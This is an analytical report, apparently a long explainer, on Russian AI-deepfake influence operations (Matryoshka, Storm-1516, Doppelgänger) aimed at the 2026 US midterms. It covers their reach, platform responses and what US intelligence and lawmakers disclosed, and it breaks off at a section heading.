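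The operators may need only an occasional success, like the fake E! News video about USAID that Elon Musk shared in 2025. In *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025), experts said this one success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile to its funders, because AI had made the other attempts so cheap. If so, the danger comes from the rare post that someone famous shares, and the typical post's tiny audience is a poor measure of it. But researchers have not reported anyone of Musk's prominence sharing the celebrity clips, so this is a reason to watch the network, not evidence that its September videos reached many people.

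### Did news coverage spread the clips further than the bots?

News coverage of the videos almost certainly reached more people than the posts themselves. Few real users came across the posts, and bots raise the view count without anyone seeing the clip. ISD had found that the network's posts about Germany also appeared to have limited direct reach unless the media or others amplified them. A single article in a large national outlet can easily draw more than a few thousand readers, and by 16 October The Stochastic Parrot was comparing material from 18 outlets, including Bloomberg, Mother Jones and AFP. Nobody has published a measurement of the coverage's combined audience, though.

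A user who came across the fake Sarah Jessica Parker video on X might have believed it, whereas a reader of MS NOW learned from the headline that the video was doctored. The coverage mostly worked against the operators if they wanted Democratic supporters to abandon the party, but it helped if they wanted attention or press coverage to show a client. The dispute over coverage therefore depends partly on the operators' aim, and the evidence for that is indirect.

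MS NOW's story was a borderline case under ISD's test for when to write about the network. No post had caught on with real users, but the network had turned to an American election, which arguably counts as a change of tactics. Voters also had an interest in knowing about the campaign, particularly after cuts to the federal offices that issued warnings in 2024.

Publishing also gave the operators material for new fakes, including those of Brandy Zadrozny. The Insider limited the risk of spreading the videos by describing them without linking to the posts, and MS NOW limited the risk of exaggerating their reach by reporting how little engagement they had. The most misleading detail in the coverage was probably the view count, which the operators had faked to make a clip with a tiny audience seem viral.

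### X's suspension of 13,000 accounts

On 14 October, X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts belonging to three suspected influence operations linked to Russia, Iran and China. The operations used fake profiles to post and amplify content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", according to Grenada Chronicle's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera. X said it found the accounts through "proactive sweeps and investigations" under its rules on spam and coordinated fake behaviour.

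*X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X did not disclose how many accounts were linked to each country, so the number of Russian accounts is not publicly known. Dividing the total by three would be a guess, since one network could account for nearly all of it. X, then called Twitter, was more specific in 2021, when it announced the suspension of 238 accounts apparently operating from Iran.

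The statement, as Sunil quotes it, does not mention Matryoshka either. Some of the network's accounts may be among the 13,000, because Graphika found in September that X had suspended the accounts that shared the first American videos. But the Russian accounts could equally have belonged to Doppelgänger, which was using more than a thousand accounts to spread its posts that month.

Thirteen thousand accounts is also a small number for X. The company told British MPs that it had suspended more than 800 million accounts for manipulation in one year, and named Russia as the most active state, according to de Wolfe's *Elon Musk's platform X suspends 800 million accounts in one year*. At that rate, X suspends 13,000 accounts about every nine minutes. Most of the 800 million were presumably ordinary spam, so the comparison is little evidence of how hard X looked for foreign operations, but it does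 show how easily people can create new accounts.

Suspensions do limited damage to Matryoshka because X may be removing single-use accounts that the operators have already finished with. X has to act before real users or reporters see a post to reduce the network's reach. It could also remove bot views from the public count so that they no longer make posts look popular. X is best placed to determine how many real people saw the videos because it has records of which accounts loaded them.

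### Bluesky and Community Notes

In spring 2025, Bluesky was better than X at removing the network's posts, but it had a serious security problem. Both platforms were removing more of the posts than before. ISD thought they might have become more aware of the operation, or its use of bots might have been so blatant that it triggered their automated systems.

A year later, the operators were hijacking real people's Bluesky accounts, which had a history and sometimes followers, unlike new bots. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) puts the number of hijacked accounts in the hundreds. Bluesky said in May that it had removed thousands of posts since April, according to NewsX's *Bluesky profiles hacked by Russia to push fake news on Ukraine*. Many victims learned of the hijacking only when Bluesky suspended their accounts and asked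 them to reset their login details. One heard about the fake post on his account from a New York Times reporter and deleted it himself. These figures predate the midterm videos, so they do not show how quickly Bluesky removed the fakes about Senate candidates in September.

X relies heavily on Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write. A note appears under a post once enough raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. In its October announcement, X said that users could report election posts and request a note, and that it might label posts itself in urgent cases.

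NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, found that 93.1% of false claims about the midterms had no Community Note, AFP reported. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP did not explain the calculation. NewsGuard's tracker listed 27 false claims on 19 October, and no whole number out of 27 gives 93.1%, so the figure must come from a different count, possibly of individual posts.

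The tracker recorded 382 appearances of the 27 claims across 12 platforms. About 210 of those appearances (55%) were on X, and 14 of the claims began there. NewsGuard counted false claims from any source, including Americans, so these numbers do not measure how X handled Matryoshka. They do suggest that a user who saw one of the fake celebrities could not rely on finding a correction below the post.

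## The false accusation against James Talarico and the posts about Israel

The most widely seen Russian fake of the midterms was probably a video falsely accusing James Talarico of sexually assaulting a pupil when he was a schoolteacher. It was one of two videos making the accusation on X on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, and had about 857,000 views within a day. Researchers attributed both to Storm-1516 rather than Matryoshka. Storm-1516 had made the same accusation against another Democrat in 2024. In October 2026, a third Russian operation, Doppelgänger, was also posting in bulk about Democrats and Israel, but its posts drew very little response.

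### From a new account to a large audience

An X account created in September, with few followers, posted the two videos at 10:10 a.m. Texas time on Tuesday 20 October, according to the time encoded in the post's ID number. Its profile placed it in the United States, but X had added a public notice that the account might be using a proxy, which can hide a user's location. The account used the name of a real man Talarico had taught at a middle school in San Antonio. In the videos, someone claiming to be that man said Talarico had assaulted him in 2012.

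NPR reported that fifteen accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified them as bots. The newsletter article *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) calls them marketing bots, which suggests that the operators hired them instead of building their own.

The accusation reached a larger audience at about 10 p.m. in Texas, some 12 hours after the first post, when three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. One large account that spread the accusation had more than 185,000 followers, according to Sellers. Researchers told NPR that all three accounts had previously amplified stories from Storm-1516. One of the three had also advertised for paid partnerships on X, but nobody has published evidence that anyone paid it for this post.

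Other accounts soon began replying to politicians and journalists with posts from the large accounts. Matryoshka also sends its fakes to journalists, but its replies usually lead back to an obscure account. A reporter who followed one of the Talarico replies would have found a popular account and a story that already seemed to be spreading.

Lead Stories saved a copy of the original post at 11:54 a.m. on Wednesday, so the account was apparently still online nearly 26 hours after it published the videos. By late Wednesday X had suspended it and one of the three large accounts, but the video had already drawn most of a million views. The other two large accounts had taken down their posts. MPR News reported that copies were still online the following Tuesday, some with hundreds of shares.

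### The former pupil's denial

The real former pupil spoke to the fact-checkers by phone on Wednesday. "It's not me," he says in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), calling the video "very bad AI". He said Talarico had never abused him and had been "a great teacher". He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page to make the videos.

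This is stronger evidence than the denials from celebrities' publicists in September. The publicists could say only that an actor had not made a video, but the former pupil could also speak about the supposed crime because the videos presented him as its victim.

Lead Stories also ran both videos through Hive's detection tool, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, so the scores support the denial but don't prove it. The fact-checkers also noticed that the lips did not quite match the words, the voice was flat, and the man's body and the background stayed unusually still.

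Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" for the slander, in a statement MPR News quoted.

### Swapping faces on real actors

Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films a real actor and uses AI to give the actor someone else's face. Software tracks the position and expression of the actor's face in each frame and replaces it with a face built from photographs of the other person. A few photographs from social media can be enough. The result looks more natural than a wholly generated person because it keeps the actor's gestures, breathing and surroundings. The forgers don't need a recording of the victim's voice if viewers have never heard it, and hardly any Texas voters would have recognised this man's voice.

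The makers may not have used this method on the Talarico videos. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, told the Associated Press that AI had probably generated the one he analysed. The stillness that Lead Stories noticed also fits an animated photograph better than a filmed actor, whose shoulders and hands would normally move. Graphika judged the videos "very likely" deepfakes, a term that covers both methods.

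### Four figures for the views

News reports gave at least four figures for the audience. Straight Arrow News, which Sellers cites, counted more than 500,000 views by Wednesday on posts repeating the accusation. The threat intelligence company Alethea found that one of the two videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) gives "close to a million" in its subheading, a figure from The New York Times. Shalev (2026) wrote in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* on election day that the video had drawn more than 1.3 million views.

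Alethea had also given The New York Times a figure of more than 850,000, so "close to a million" is probably the same measurement, rounded up. The lowest figure may date from earlier on Wednesday. Shalev's figure is from two weeks later and could include the second video, or the copies that stayed online after X removed the original, but he does not say how it was calculated. Alethea's 857,000 is the best of the four because it has a named source and covers a single video over 24 hours. If those 24 hours began with the first post, the large accounts had been sharing the video for only about half of that time.

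These figures don't show how many people saw the video, and bots may have supplied some of the views. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found inflated counts on posts about Democratic candidates as well as celebrities, but no published analysis shows whether the Talarico video's count was inflated. The video still almost certainly reached far more people than the celebrity clips, whose most popular posts had drawn only dozens of interactions. Accounts with established followings shared the accusation, and a week later individual copies had hundreds of shares.

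### Why researchers blamed Storm-1516

Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October, a day after they appeared. The Gnida Project reached the same conclusion. So did Clemson and ISD, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

Part of the evidence is that the accusation against Talarico resembles an earlier one. Sellers quotes Linvill as saying, "The story is recycled." In October 2024 Storm-1516 released a video in which a man posing as a former student accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and, like Talarico, a former schoolteacher, of sexual abuse. One of the videos promoting that accusation got millions of views.

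Linvill also found that the accounts sharing the October videos had shared Storm-1516's earlier material. Neither this nor the similarity to the Walz fake would be enough alone to identify the group, since the Walz fake was famous enough to copy and an influencer who sells posts may sell them to anyone. But an imitator would have had to copy the old script, use the same distributors and deceive several research groups at once.

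Before the election, fake videos also targeted two other Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Both videos used genuine local news broadcasts dubbed with new words in synthetic voices, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). YAC News is a campaigning site, but the Associated Press also reported on the Brown video. The video showed pictures of former Brown staff members, including a former intern who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Farid called the video "a fairly low-tech fake". Linvill thought the same network had probably made it.

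The Brown and Talarico videos both attached invented claims to people who had worked with or studied under the candidate. Anyone who looked up the name would have found a real person with that connection, which would have made the story seem more credible until a reporter contacted that person.

### The link to Russian military intelligence

Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren first noticed Storm-1516 in late 2023, when new YouTube channels began posting videos of supposed whistleblowers describing corruption in Ukraine. VIGINUM, the French agency, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 35 targeted Ukraine's leaders and about 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States.

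Many of the people behind Storm-1516 seem to have come from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 election. In Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024), Linvill called Storm-1516 "IRA 2.0" and said it had the same people and network. Microsoft calls it a likely offshoot. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who created the troll factory, died in August 2023. Public evidence suggests that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, has paid for the work since then.

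According to YAC News, the US Treasury found in December 2024 that the GRU had paid a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. The Treasury sanctioned the think tank over deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 election. Britain sanctioned it a year later for coordinating support for Storm-1516. Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that GRU Unit 29155 funded the servers and the AI tools that produced the videos, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. Western officials have linked the same unit to the attempted poisoning of former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

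This account has gaps. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that VIGINUM treated the American sanctions as a sign that the think tank may make Storm-1516's videos, not as proof that it does. The Washington Post reported that a suspected officer of Unit 29155 had financed and coordinated the operation from the start. VIGINUM corroborated his links to the operation but could not confirm his direct involvement. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in blaming the GRU, but the American and British governments reached compatible conclusions.

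Two governments have publicly connected Storm-1516 to named organisations and said who paid them. No government has published anything comparable about Matryoshka. The sanctions predate the midterms, so they show who was behind the operation in earlier years, but not who ordered the videos about Talarico. YAC News, which is hostile to Trump, says no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and the Trump campaign or any Republican organisation.

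### Growth and paid influencers

In the spring of 2026, Bloomberg reporters linked nearly 200 posts to Storm-1516 and found that its output had doubled in the first three months of the year compared with the same period of 2025, according to a summary of the Bloomberg podcast episode *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (Big Take, 2026). Hungary's April election may explain part of the rise. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) lists Hungary, the United States and Germany among the countries where the operation has been accused of interfering in elections. The count also depends on how many fakes researchers find, so some of the increase could reflect better detection.

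Big Take traces one fake story. A woman posing as a former employee of the jeweller Cartier claimed on Instagram that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million in its New York shop. Zelenska was in Canada on the day of the supposed purchase. The story then ran as paid content in a Nigerian outlet, and later on DC Weekly, a site run from Moscow that looks like an American newspaper. The story briefly made up 11% of all online conversation about the Zelenskys.

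VIGINUM similarly describes the usual route, in which a throwaway account or a paid stranger posts the fake, websites posing as news outlets report it, and Russian state media and embassies pass it on. In the Talarico case, the operators seem to have skipped the fake news sites. The accusation went from an unknown account to large ones in about 12 hours. That speed suited a story released two weeks before election day, when publishing a series of false articles first would have used up valuable time.

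Linvill compared Storm-1516's paid influencers to an advertising agency working for a shoe company. They know their followers and how to phrase a message for them. They also make the operation harder to stop, because X can easily suspend a month-old account with few followers, but suspending a popular one angers its audience, and the owner may sincerely believe the story. Bloomberg found that, during its investigation, X removed only about 20 of the accounts that frequently spread Storm-1516's fakes, and that fewer than 20% of the posts Bloomberg had identified carried a Community Note. One false story about Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, had at least 2.3 million views and no warning label.

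### Doppelgänger's posts about Israel

Doppelgänger posted far more often about the midterms in October than Storm-1516 did, but had much less effect. Starting on 7 October, the third anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel, more than 50 fake accounts on X posted in what Alethea called synchronised waves. Many of the accounts posed as Israeli women. They wrote that the Democrats had abandoned Israel and that support for it was collapsing in both American parties, according to Internetua, which summarised The New York Times's report on Alethea's research.

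The operators had no audience of their own, so they then used a separate network of more than 1,000 accounts to place these posts in busy discussions about other subjects. About 20 accounts distributed the posts for every account that wrote them.

Many of the posts linked to forged articles on copies of real news websites, the trick that gave Doppelgänger its name. Months before the vote, the security company Check Point Research listed copies of major outlets among the threats to the midterms, according to TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026). The 5,000 sites in the headline also include phishing pages and fake donation portals, so the figure doesn't show how many belonged to Doppelgänger.

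Israel is a sensible subject for an operation meant to divide Democrats, because the party's voters and politicians already disagree about it. Posts about Israel also don't show the Kremlin's interests in Ukraine, which makes them less obviously Russian. The fake Israeli women could also address American and Israeli voters at once. Israel was due to vote on 27 October, and Alethea found Doppelgänger posts aimed at Israeli voters too. It tracked others aimed at France, which votes in April 2027.

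None of the posts got many views or interactions. Lisa Kaplan believes they probably still reached an audience, partly because of the comments beneath them. Those comments could have come from other fake accounts, and the summary of her findings gives no number of real readers. US officials told The New York Times that they did not know of this campaign, though intelligence agencies had noticed Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency becoming more active before the midterms.

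### How the three operations compare

| | Matryoshka | Storm-1516 | Doppelgänger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Unconfirmed, possibly the Social Design Agency | Former troll-factory staff, with funding linked to the GRU | The Social Design Agency |
| Typical fake | Short clip with a news outlet's logo and a cloned voice | Testimony from a supposed witness | Post linking to a cloned news site |
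| How it spreads | Bots and replies to journalists and fact-checkers | Influencers with large followings | Mass posting in busy discussions |
| Highest reported views for one midterm fake | About 200,000, probably inflated by bots | About 857,000 in 24 hours | No post with many views |

All three operations used someone else's credibility to attack Democrats, whether a film star's, a former pupil's or a newspaper's. In October, Matryoshka also posted about Israel, blaming Democrats for an attempt to hijack a FlyDubai plane bound for Tel Aviv. It had made corruption accusations against two senators outside its original nine targets, Cory Booker of New Jersey and John Hickenlooper of Colorado.

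Little of this was new. Graphika reported on 23 October that the operations active in the midterms had also targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere during 2026, using AI-generated audio and impersonating politicians, celebrities and news outlets. Linvill counted "half a dozen other countries" targeted in six months. In September DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described an attempt to undermine international trust in those states' ability to defend themselves. An operation that targets so many countries can reuse a script and change little more than the names, as Storm-1516 did with Walz and Talarico.

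No public evidence shows that anyone coordinated the three campaigns, but they may share a supervisor. Big Take reports that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Russia's presidential administration, oversees Storm-1516. The administration is also the Social Design Agency's client. A shared supervisor would help explain why operations with different staff and funding chose the same party, but so would a general understanding among Russian contractors of what the Kremlin wants.

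The quality of the AI had little to do with the difference in reach. Matryoshka had made scores of clips about celebrities and candidates by mid-October, some with convincing footage taken from Cameo. The Talarico video looked fake to the man it impersonated and to the fact-checkers, yet it drew several times as many views in a day. The subject may account for part of the gap, because an accusation of sexual assault against a candidate in a close race is more shocking than an actor's change of mind. Distribution probably mattered more, since Matryoshka's fake E! News report about USAID had also found a large audience only through popular American accounts.

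## What US intelligence concluded and how it became public

By September 2026 US intelligence agencies had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised an online influence campaign before the midterms, but they did not announce it. The public heard about it from officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times and, a month later, from two Democratic lawmakers who had received a classified report. Several news outlets then credited US intelligence in headlines with tracing the fake celebrity videos to Russia, although no official is on record as having traced them there.

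### From Gabbard's testimony to the leak

On 18 March 2026, six months before the first leak, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. It left out foreign threats to elections. Senator Mark Warner asked whether she meant that there was "no foreign threat to our elections" that year. According to Reuters (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay 2026), she said the agencies had identified none. Her statement may be consistent with the later finding, because the Kremlin may have authorised its campaign after March.

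In June, Democratic senators told five agencies to meet their legal duty to share election intelligence (Office of Senator Warner, *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings*, 2026). On 2 July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, who had replaced Gabbard. They reminded him of testimony that no credible information pointed to a foreign intent or capability to damage election infrastructure. They also asked to see any intelligence on past elections before the administration declassified it.

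Later that month President Trump gave a prime-time address that drew on declassified intelligence about China's acquisition of American voter data. The released material did not show that Beijing had changed any votes, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react if Trump alleges* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reposted. So the administration was willing to publish some election intelligence. Its intelligence on Russia may have come from more sensitive sources, but the administration has not said so.

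### The New York Times report of 18 September

The newspaper drew on classified assessments, current and former officials, and private researchers. According to NV's summary, the central finding came from the assessments, which concluded that the Kremlin had authorised another digital campaign to spread content on social media and amplify divisions among Americans.

Officials considered the campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier Russian efforts. Torres gives two reasons from the same article: Moscow was busy with the war in Ukraine, and it regarded midterms as less important than presidential elections. Officials also thought Russia mainly wanted to cause chaos rather than help one party. They had found no evidence that Russia was trying to compromise voting equipment.

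Graphika attributed the fake videos about Democratic Senate candidates to Matryoshka. Neither summary credits an official with that judgement.

NV wrote that the agencies had reached their conclusion "in recent months". The earliest American videos that Graphika found date from 10 September, eight days before the article, so at least some of the assessments must be older than the videos. Analysts could have learned that Moscow had approved a campaign, for example from an intercepted message, without having seen any of the videos. They could also have updated their assessments once the videos appeared, but neither summary mentions an update.

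"Authorised" is also fairly vague, since it could mean that President Vladimir Putin gave an order or that someone in his administration approved a contractor's plan. Neither summary identifies who gave the approval, which operation received it or the agencies' level of confidence. The 2017 assessment of the 2016 election was much more specific on these points.

### The failed briefing of 15 October

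On Thursday 15 October, intelligence officials tried to give election staff a classified briefing on threats to the midterms, but it did not go ahead because they could not set up a secure virtual connection. According to Internetua's summary of a New York Times article published the next day, it would have been the first such briefing in more than two years, although they had been routine in earlier election cycles. A US official confirmed the technical problem and hoped to hold the briefing the following week. No public account shows whether that happened.

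Election staff probably missed little urgent information because of the failure. These briefings usually contain background material, not intelligence that federal or local officials need to act on at once. But with 19 days left before the vote, any delay used up much of the time in which that background would have helped. No one has shown that staff cuts caused the failure, though critics of the cuts had warned about this link between the agencies and the people who run elections.

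The same article contains the most specific reported statement by any US official about who was behind the Russian activity. Officials had noticed more activity by Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency, and they confirmed that Russian campaigns had increased in the United States, Israel and France, the three countries where Alethea had tracked Doppelgänger's posts. The officials didn't know about the posts Alethea had found, so they were apparently relying on their own intelligence.

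### The classified report to Congress

Congress received its report on Tuesday 20 October from the office of Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in July. Journalists also called it an assessment, an update and a briefing, but these were probably all the same thing, since NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026) mentions one classified report, received that day. According to Landay, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, had asked Clayton for the information.

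Storm-1516's first video about James Talarico went online the same Tuesday. Analysts need time to write and clear a document for Congress, so the report almost certainly did not cover that video, though a reader who saw both stories that week could easily have assumed it did.

Warner and Himes complained that Congress had still not received the reports the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election. The section of Title 50 on threats to elections sets intervals of 180 and 90 days, so they may have had another requirement in mind. They blamed Gabbard and Pulte, who Warner said had "zero interest in complying with the law here". But for the midterms, the three deadlines were 6 July, 4 September and 4 October, and the last two fell after Clayton's confirmation. Warner still credited Clayton with repairing some of the gaps, and *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of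 midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that the lawmakers had better access under him.

### The roundtable of 21 October

Warner and Himes met reporters at the Capitol the next day. Both belong to the Gang of Eight, the senior lawmakers who receive the most closely held intelligence briefings. They talked mainly about how they would respond if Trump rejected a defeat, rather than about Russia. They expected him to do so, perhaps by claiming that a foreign government had hacked the vote.

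They had asked Clayton and CIA director John Ratcliffe to be reachable by phone on election day. Himes said he would go on television if the president announced at noon that Iran had attacked the election, and would say, "I'm Gang of Eight and I have received no such briefing". He admitted that this would not end the crisis. Warner wanted to be able to demand the source of any such intelligence. CBS News reported that they feared Trump might use fabricated or selectively presented material to justify seizing ballots or voting machines.

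This purpose helps explain what they chose to disclose. The most useful classified finding for them was that no country was trying to hack the voting system, because it would undercut a false claim on election day. They stated this finding clearly and repeatedly, but were vaguer about Russia's influence campaign. Matishak writes that both men "hedged at how explicit the Kremlin's actions have been".

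Himes and Warner mostly said that Russia's conduct had changed little. Himes called it "the same old, same old", and Warner compared it to "prior occasions". Himes said the Russians were putting out whatever they could to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy", including by telling Americans not to trust their voting machines. He would not give details of the false stories because the material was classified.

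The report also covered other countries. According to the two lawmakers, China was running selective efforts, often in local races and sometimes involving Chinese nationals. Iran was more anti-Trump but was probably more focused on disruption in Europe. Himes put North Korea among a "grab bag" of other actors that were still deciding whether to act.

Politico published its own account that day. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas carried a summary by the Russian outlet Agentstvo, and Lrytas' *Dėl Rusijos* (2026) gives details missing from other coverage. It reports Warner as saying that Russia was using AI to spread disinformation faster and target chosen audiences precisely. The agencies had found no evidence of attempts to hack election infrastructure or campaigns' computer networks. The finding about campaigns matters because in 2016 Russian military intelligence stole Democratic emails and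 used them to try to influence the election.

### Who made each claim

None of the classified documents are public, so the table separates claims attributed to a document from claims that officials or lawmakers made in their own words.

| Claim | Who made it | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kremlin authorised a digital influence campaign | Intelligence agencies, by September | Classified documents, described to The New York Times | NV |
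| The campaign was smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones | US officials, September | Anonymous officials | NV, Torres |
| Russia wanted chaos more than a win for one party | US officials, September | Anonymous officials | Torres |
| Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency had become more active | US officials, October | Anonymous officials | Internetua |
| Russia was "going after Democrats" | Warner, 21 October | Lawmaker, after receiving the classified report | Landay, NPR |
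| Russia opposed supporters of Ukraine in both parties | Himes and Warner, 21 October | Lawmakers, describing the classified report | NPR, CBS News |
| Russia used AI to spread falsehoods faster and target them | Warner, 21 October | Lawmaker, apparently describing the classified report | Lrytas |
| AI fakes were hurting Talarico and Jon Ossoff | Warner, 21 October | Lawmaker, citing news reports | Landay |
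| Russia was not trying to hack voting systems | US officials in September, Warner and Himes in October | Anonymous officials, then lawmakers describing the classified report | NV, Matishak |

The last claim has the best support, since people with different interests made it a month apart. It also fits the testimony that House Democrats had cited in July. But Himes went further than the officials, who had found no evidence of an attempt. He denied that there was "the capability or the intent". He also told reporters that "we have never seen an operation to actually interfere". That is too broad if interference includes attacks on voter registration, because Russian hackers got into state and local electoral boards in 2016, though not into systems that count votes.

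The Office of Senator Warner's *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026), issued in July, did not rule out attacks, but it cited findings by the Senate Intelligence Committee and ODNI that large-scale manipulation would be very hard to carry out undetected because American elections are so decentralised.

The classified report very likely describes Russia using AI, given what researchers had found by then, but the evidence that it does is thin. The statement comes from Politico's account of a lawmaker's remarks. Meduza attributes it to the report itself, while Lrytas attributes it to Warner. In Landay's October account, Warner mentions AI only in connection with news reports about Talarico and Ossoff. Matishak's, NPR's and CBS News's accounts of the roundtable don't mention Russian use of AI. In September, officials and researchers told The New York Times that AI made influence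 campaigns cheaper and faster, but that was a general concern rather than a finding about this campaign.

Anonymous officials called the campaign smaller than some earlier Russian ones, while the lawmakers, according to Lrytas, singled out the scale of Russia's activity. Both can be right, because the officials were comparing Russia with its own past and the lawmakers were comparing it with China and Iran. Russia's output may also have grown in the month between the two statements.

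### Was Russia against Democrats or against Ukraine's supporters?

Landay's Reuters story described a misinformation campaign "against Democrats". Two days later, NPR reported that the classified report showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine, and Politico's account was similar. The discrepancy could suggest that the lawmakers had told different reporters different things.

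They had said both. NPR's first story, on 21 October, includes the same remark by Warner about Democrats that Reuters used. CBS News quotes the sentence that connects the two versions. Just after Warner spoke about attacks on his own party, Himes said that Russia was also concentrating, "in a bipartisan way", on anyone who had taken a hard line over Ukraine. Reuters reported Warner's remark but not Himes's, while DiMolfetta's headline covered both.

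The two descriptions overlap a good deal. Most Democrats in Congress are friendlier to Ukraine than most Republicans, so an operation that targeted supporters of Ukraine would attack more Democrats anyway. Matishak, who also heard both men, thought they were suggesting that Russia used American aid to Ukraine as a wedge issue, as in 2022.

The public evidence that Russia targeted Democrats is much stronger than the evidence that it targeted Republicans who support Ukraine. Researchers have described dozens of fakes about Democratic candidates, and Internetua quotes Graphika's Jean Le Roux as saying that the campaigns did not target Republican candidates in the same way. Warner and Himes named no Republican whom Russia had attacked. According to summaries by Meduza and Lrytas, Politico reported that Republicans who support Ukraine could become targets, while NPR described Russia as already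 targeting them.

Nor does support for Ukraine explain Matryoshka's nine Senate targets as well as the closeness of their races does.

Still, Himes was probably passing on something in the report when he said that Republicans were also at risk. He and Warner are Democrats, and in the last two weeks of a campaign it suited them to present Russia as their own party's enemy. His remark weakened that message, and people rarely invent details that weaken their case.

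In September, anonymous officials said Moscow wanted chaos more than victory for a particular party, which is hard to reconcile with its choice of targets. A government can attack one side to make everyone angry, but if chaos were the main goal, some fakes about Republicans would be expected too. Torres noted that month that every documented example targeted a Democrat. Either the officials had seen intelligence about motives that outweighed this pattern, or they were understating Russia's preference, which was safer under a president who resents the subject of Russian help.

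### Did any official name the celebrity videos?

On 23 October Meduza ran a headline about deepfake celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, which ended "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it." The article did not support this. The headline combined two paragraphs that had different sources. The first reported what Warner and Himes had said about the classified report, and the second credited the volunteers of Antibot4Navalny, under the name Bot Blocker, with linking the celebrity videos to Matryoshka.

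Torres had done much the same a month earlier. She opened her article with the classified assessments, then immediately wrote that "the campaign" used AI videos of Hollywood celebrities. She named Graphika as the source of the attribution only further down, so readers of the opening would conclude that intelligence agencies had examined the videos.

In a milder example, the Pakistani channel Dunya News reprinted Landay's story with an added summary line saying that intelligence briefings had warned of "AI-generated misinformation". In the Reuters text, the claim about misinformation came from the briefing, and the claim about AI came from news reports. Politico's account suggests that the summary line may have been accurate, but the Reuters story did not show that. By contrast, NPR's article of 23 October kept the sources separate, with researchers describing the fakes and lawmakers describing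 the report.

No US official, named or anonymous, appears to have publicly attributed the celebrity videos to Russia before the election. Yet Bloomberg counted about 130 fake videos and newspaper pages that Matryoshka spread between 10 September and 9 October, according to Lrytas.

Warner came closest when he said that Talarico and Ossoff "in particular are being dinged" by AI fakes. Matryoshka had made videos about both men, some of them under the same hashtag as the celebrity clips. But Warner was talking about the candidates, not the celebrities, and he was repeating news reports. If a reporter then quoted him as confirmation, the reporter would be citing information that journalists had originally got from researchers.

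In October, officials mentioned the Social Design Agency together with Doppelgänger. Researchers suspect that the company also runs Matryoshka. If the researchers are right, US intelligence was watching the makers of the celebrity videos, but neither newspaper summary records the officials mentioning Matryoshka.

Meduza's headline presented a reasonable inference as an official finding, though the inference may be true. The agencies concluded that the Kremlin had approved an online campaign before the midterms, and within weeks or months a Kremlin-linked network was posting fakes about the midterms in bulk. The simplest explanation is that the videos were part of the approved campaign, but Storm-1516 and Doppelgänger were also active, and the approval could have been for either of them or for all three.

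The director is legally required to notify the intelligence committees about foreign deepfakes, but none of the accounts of the roundtable mentions such a notice. This is one more reason for caution, though it is weak evidence because the notice could be classified and the two lawmakers were speaking carefully.

### What outsiders could check

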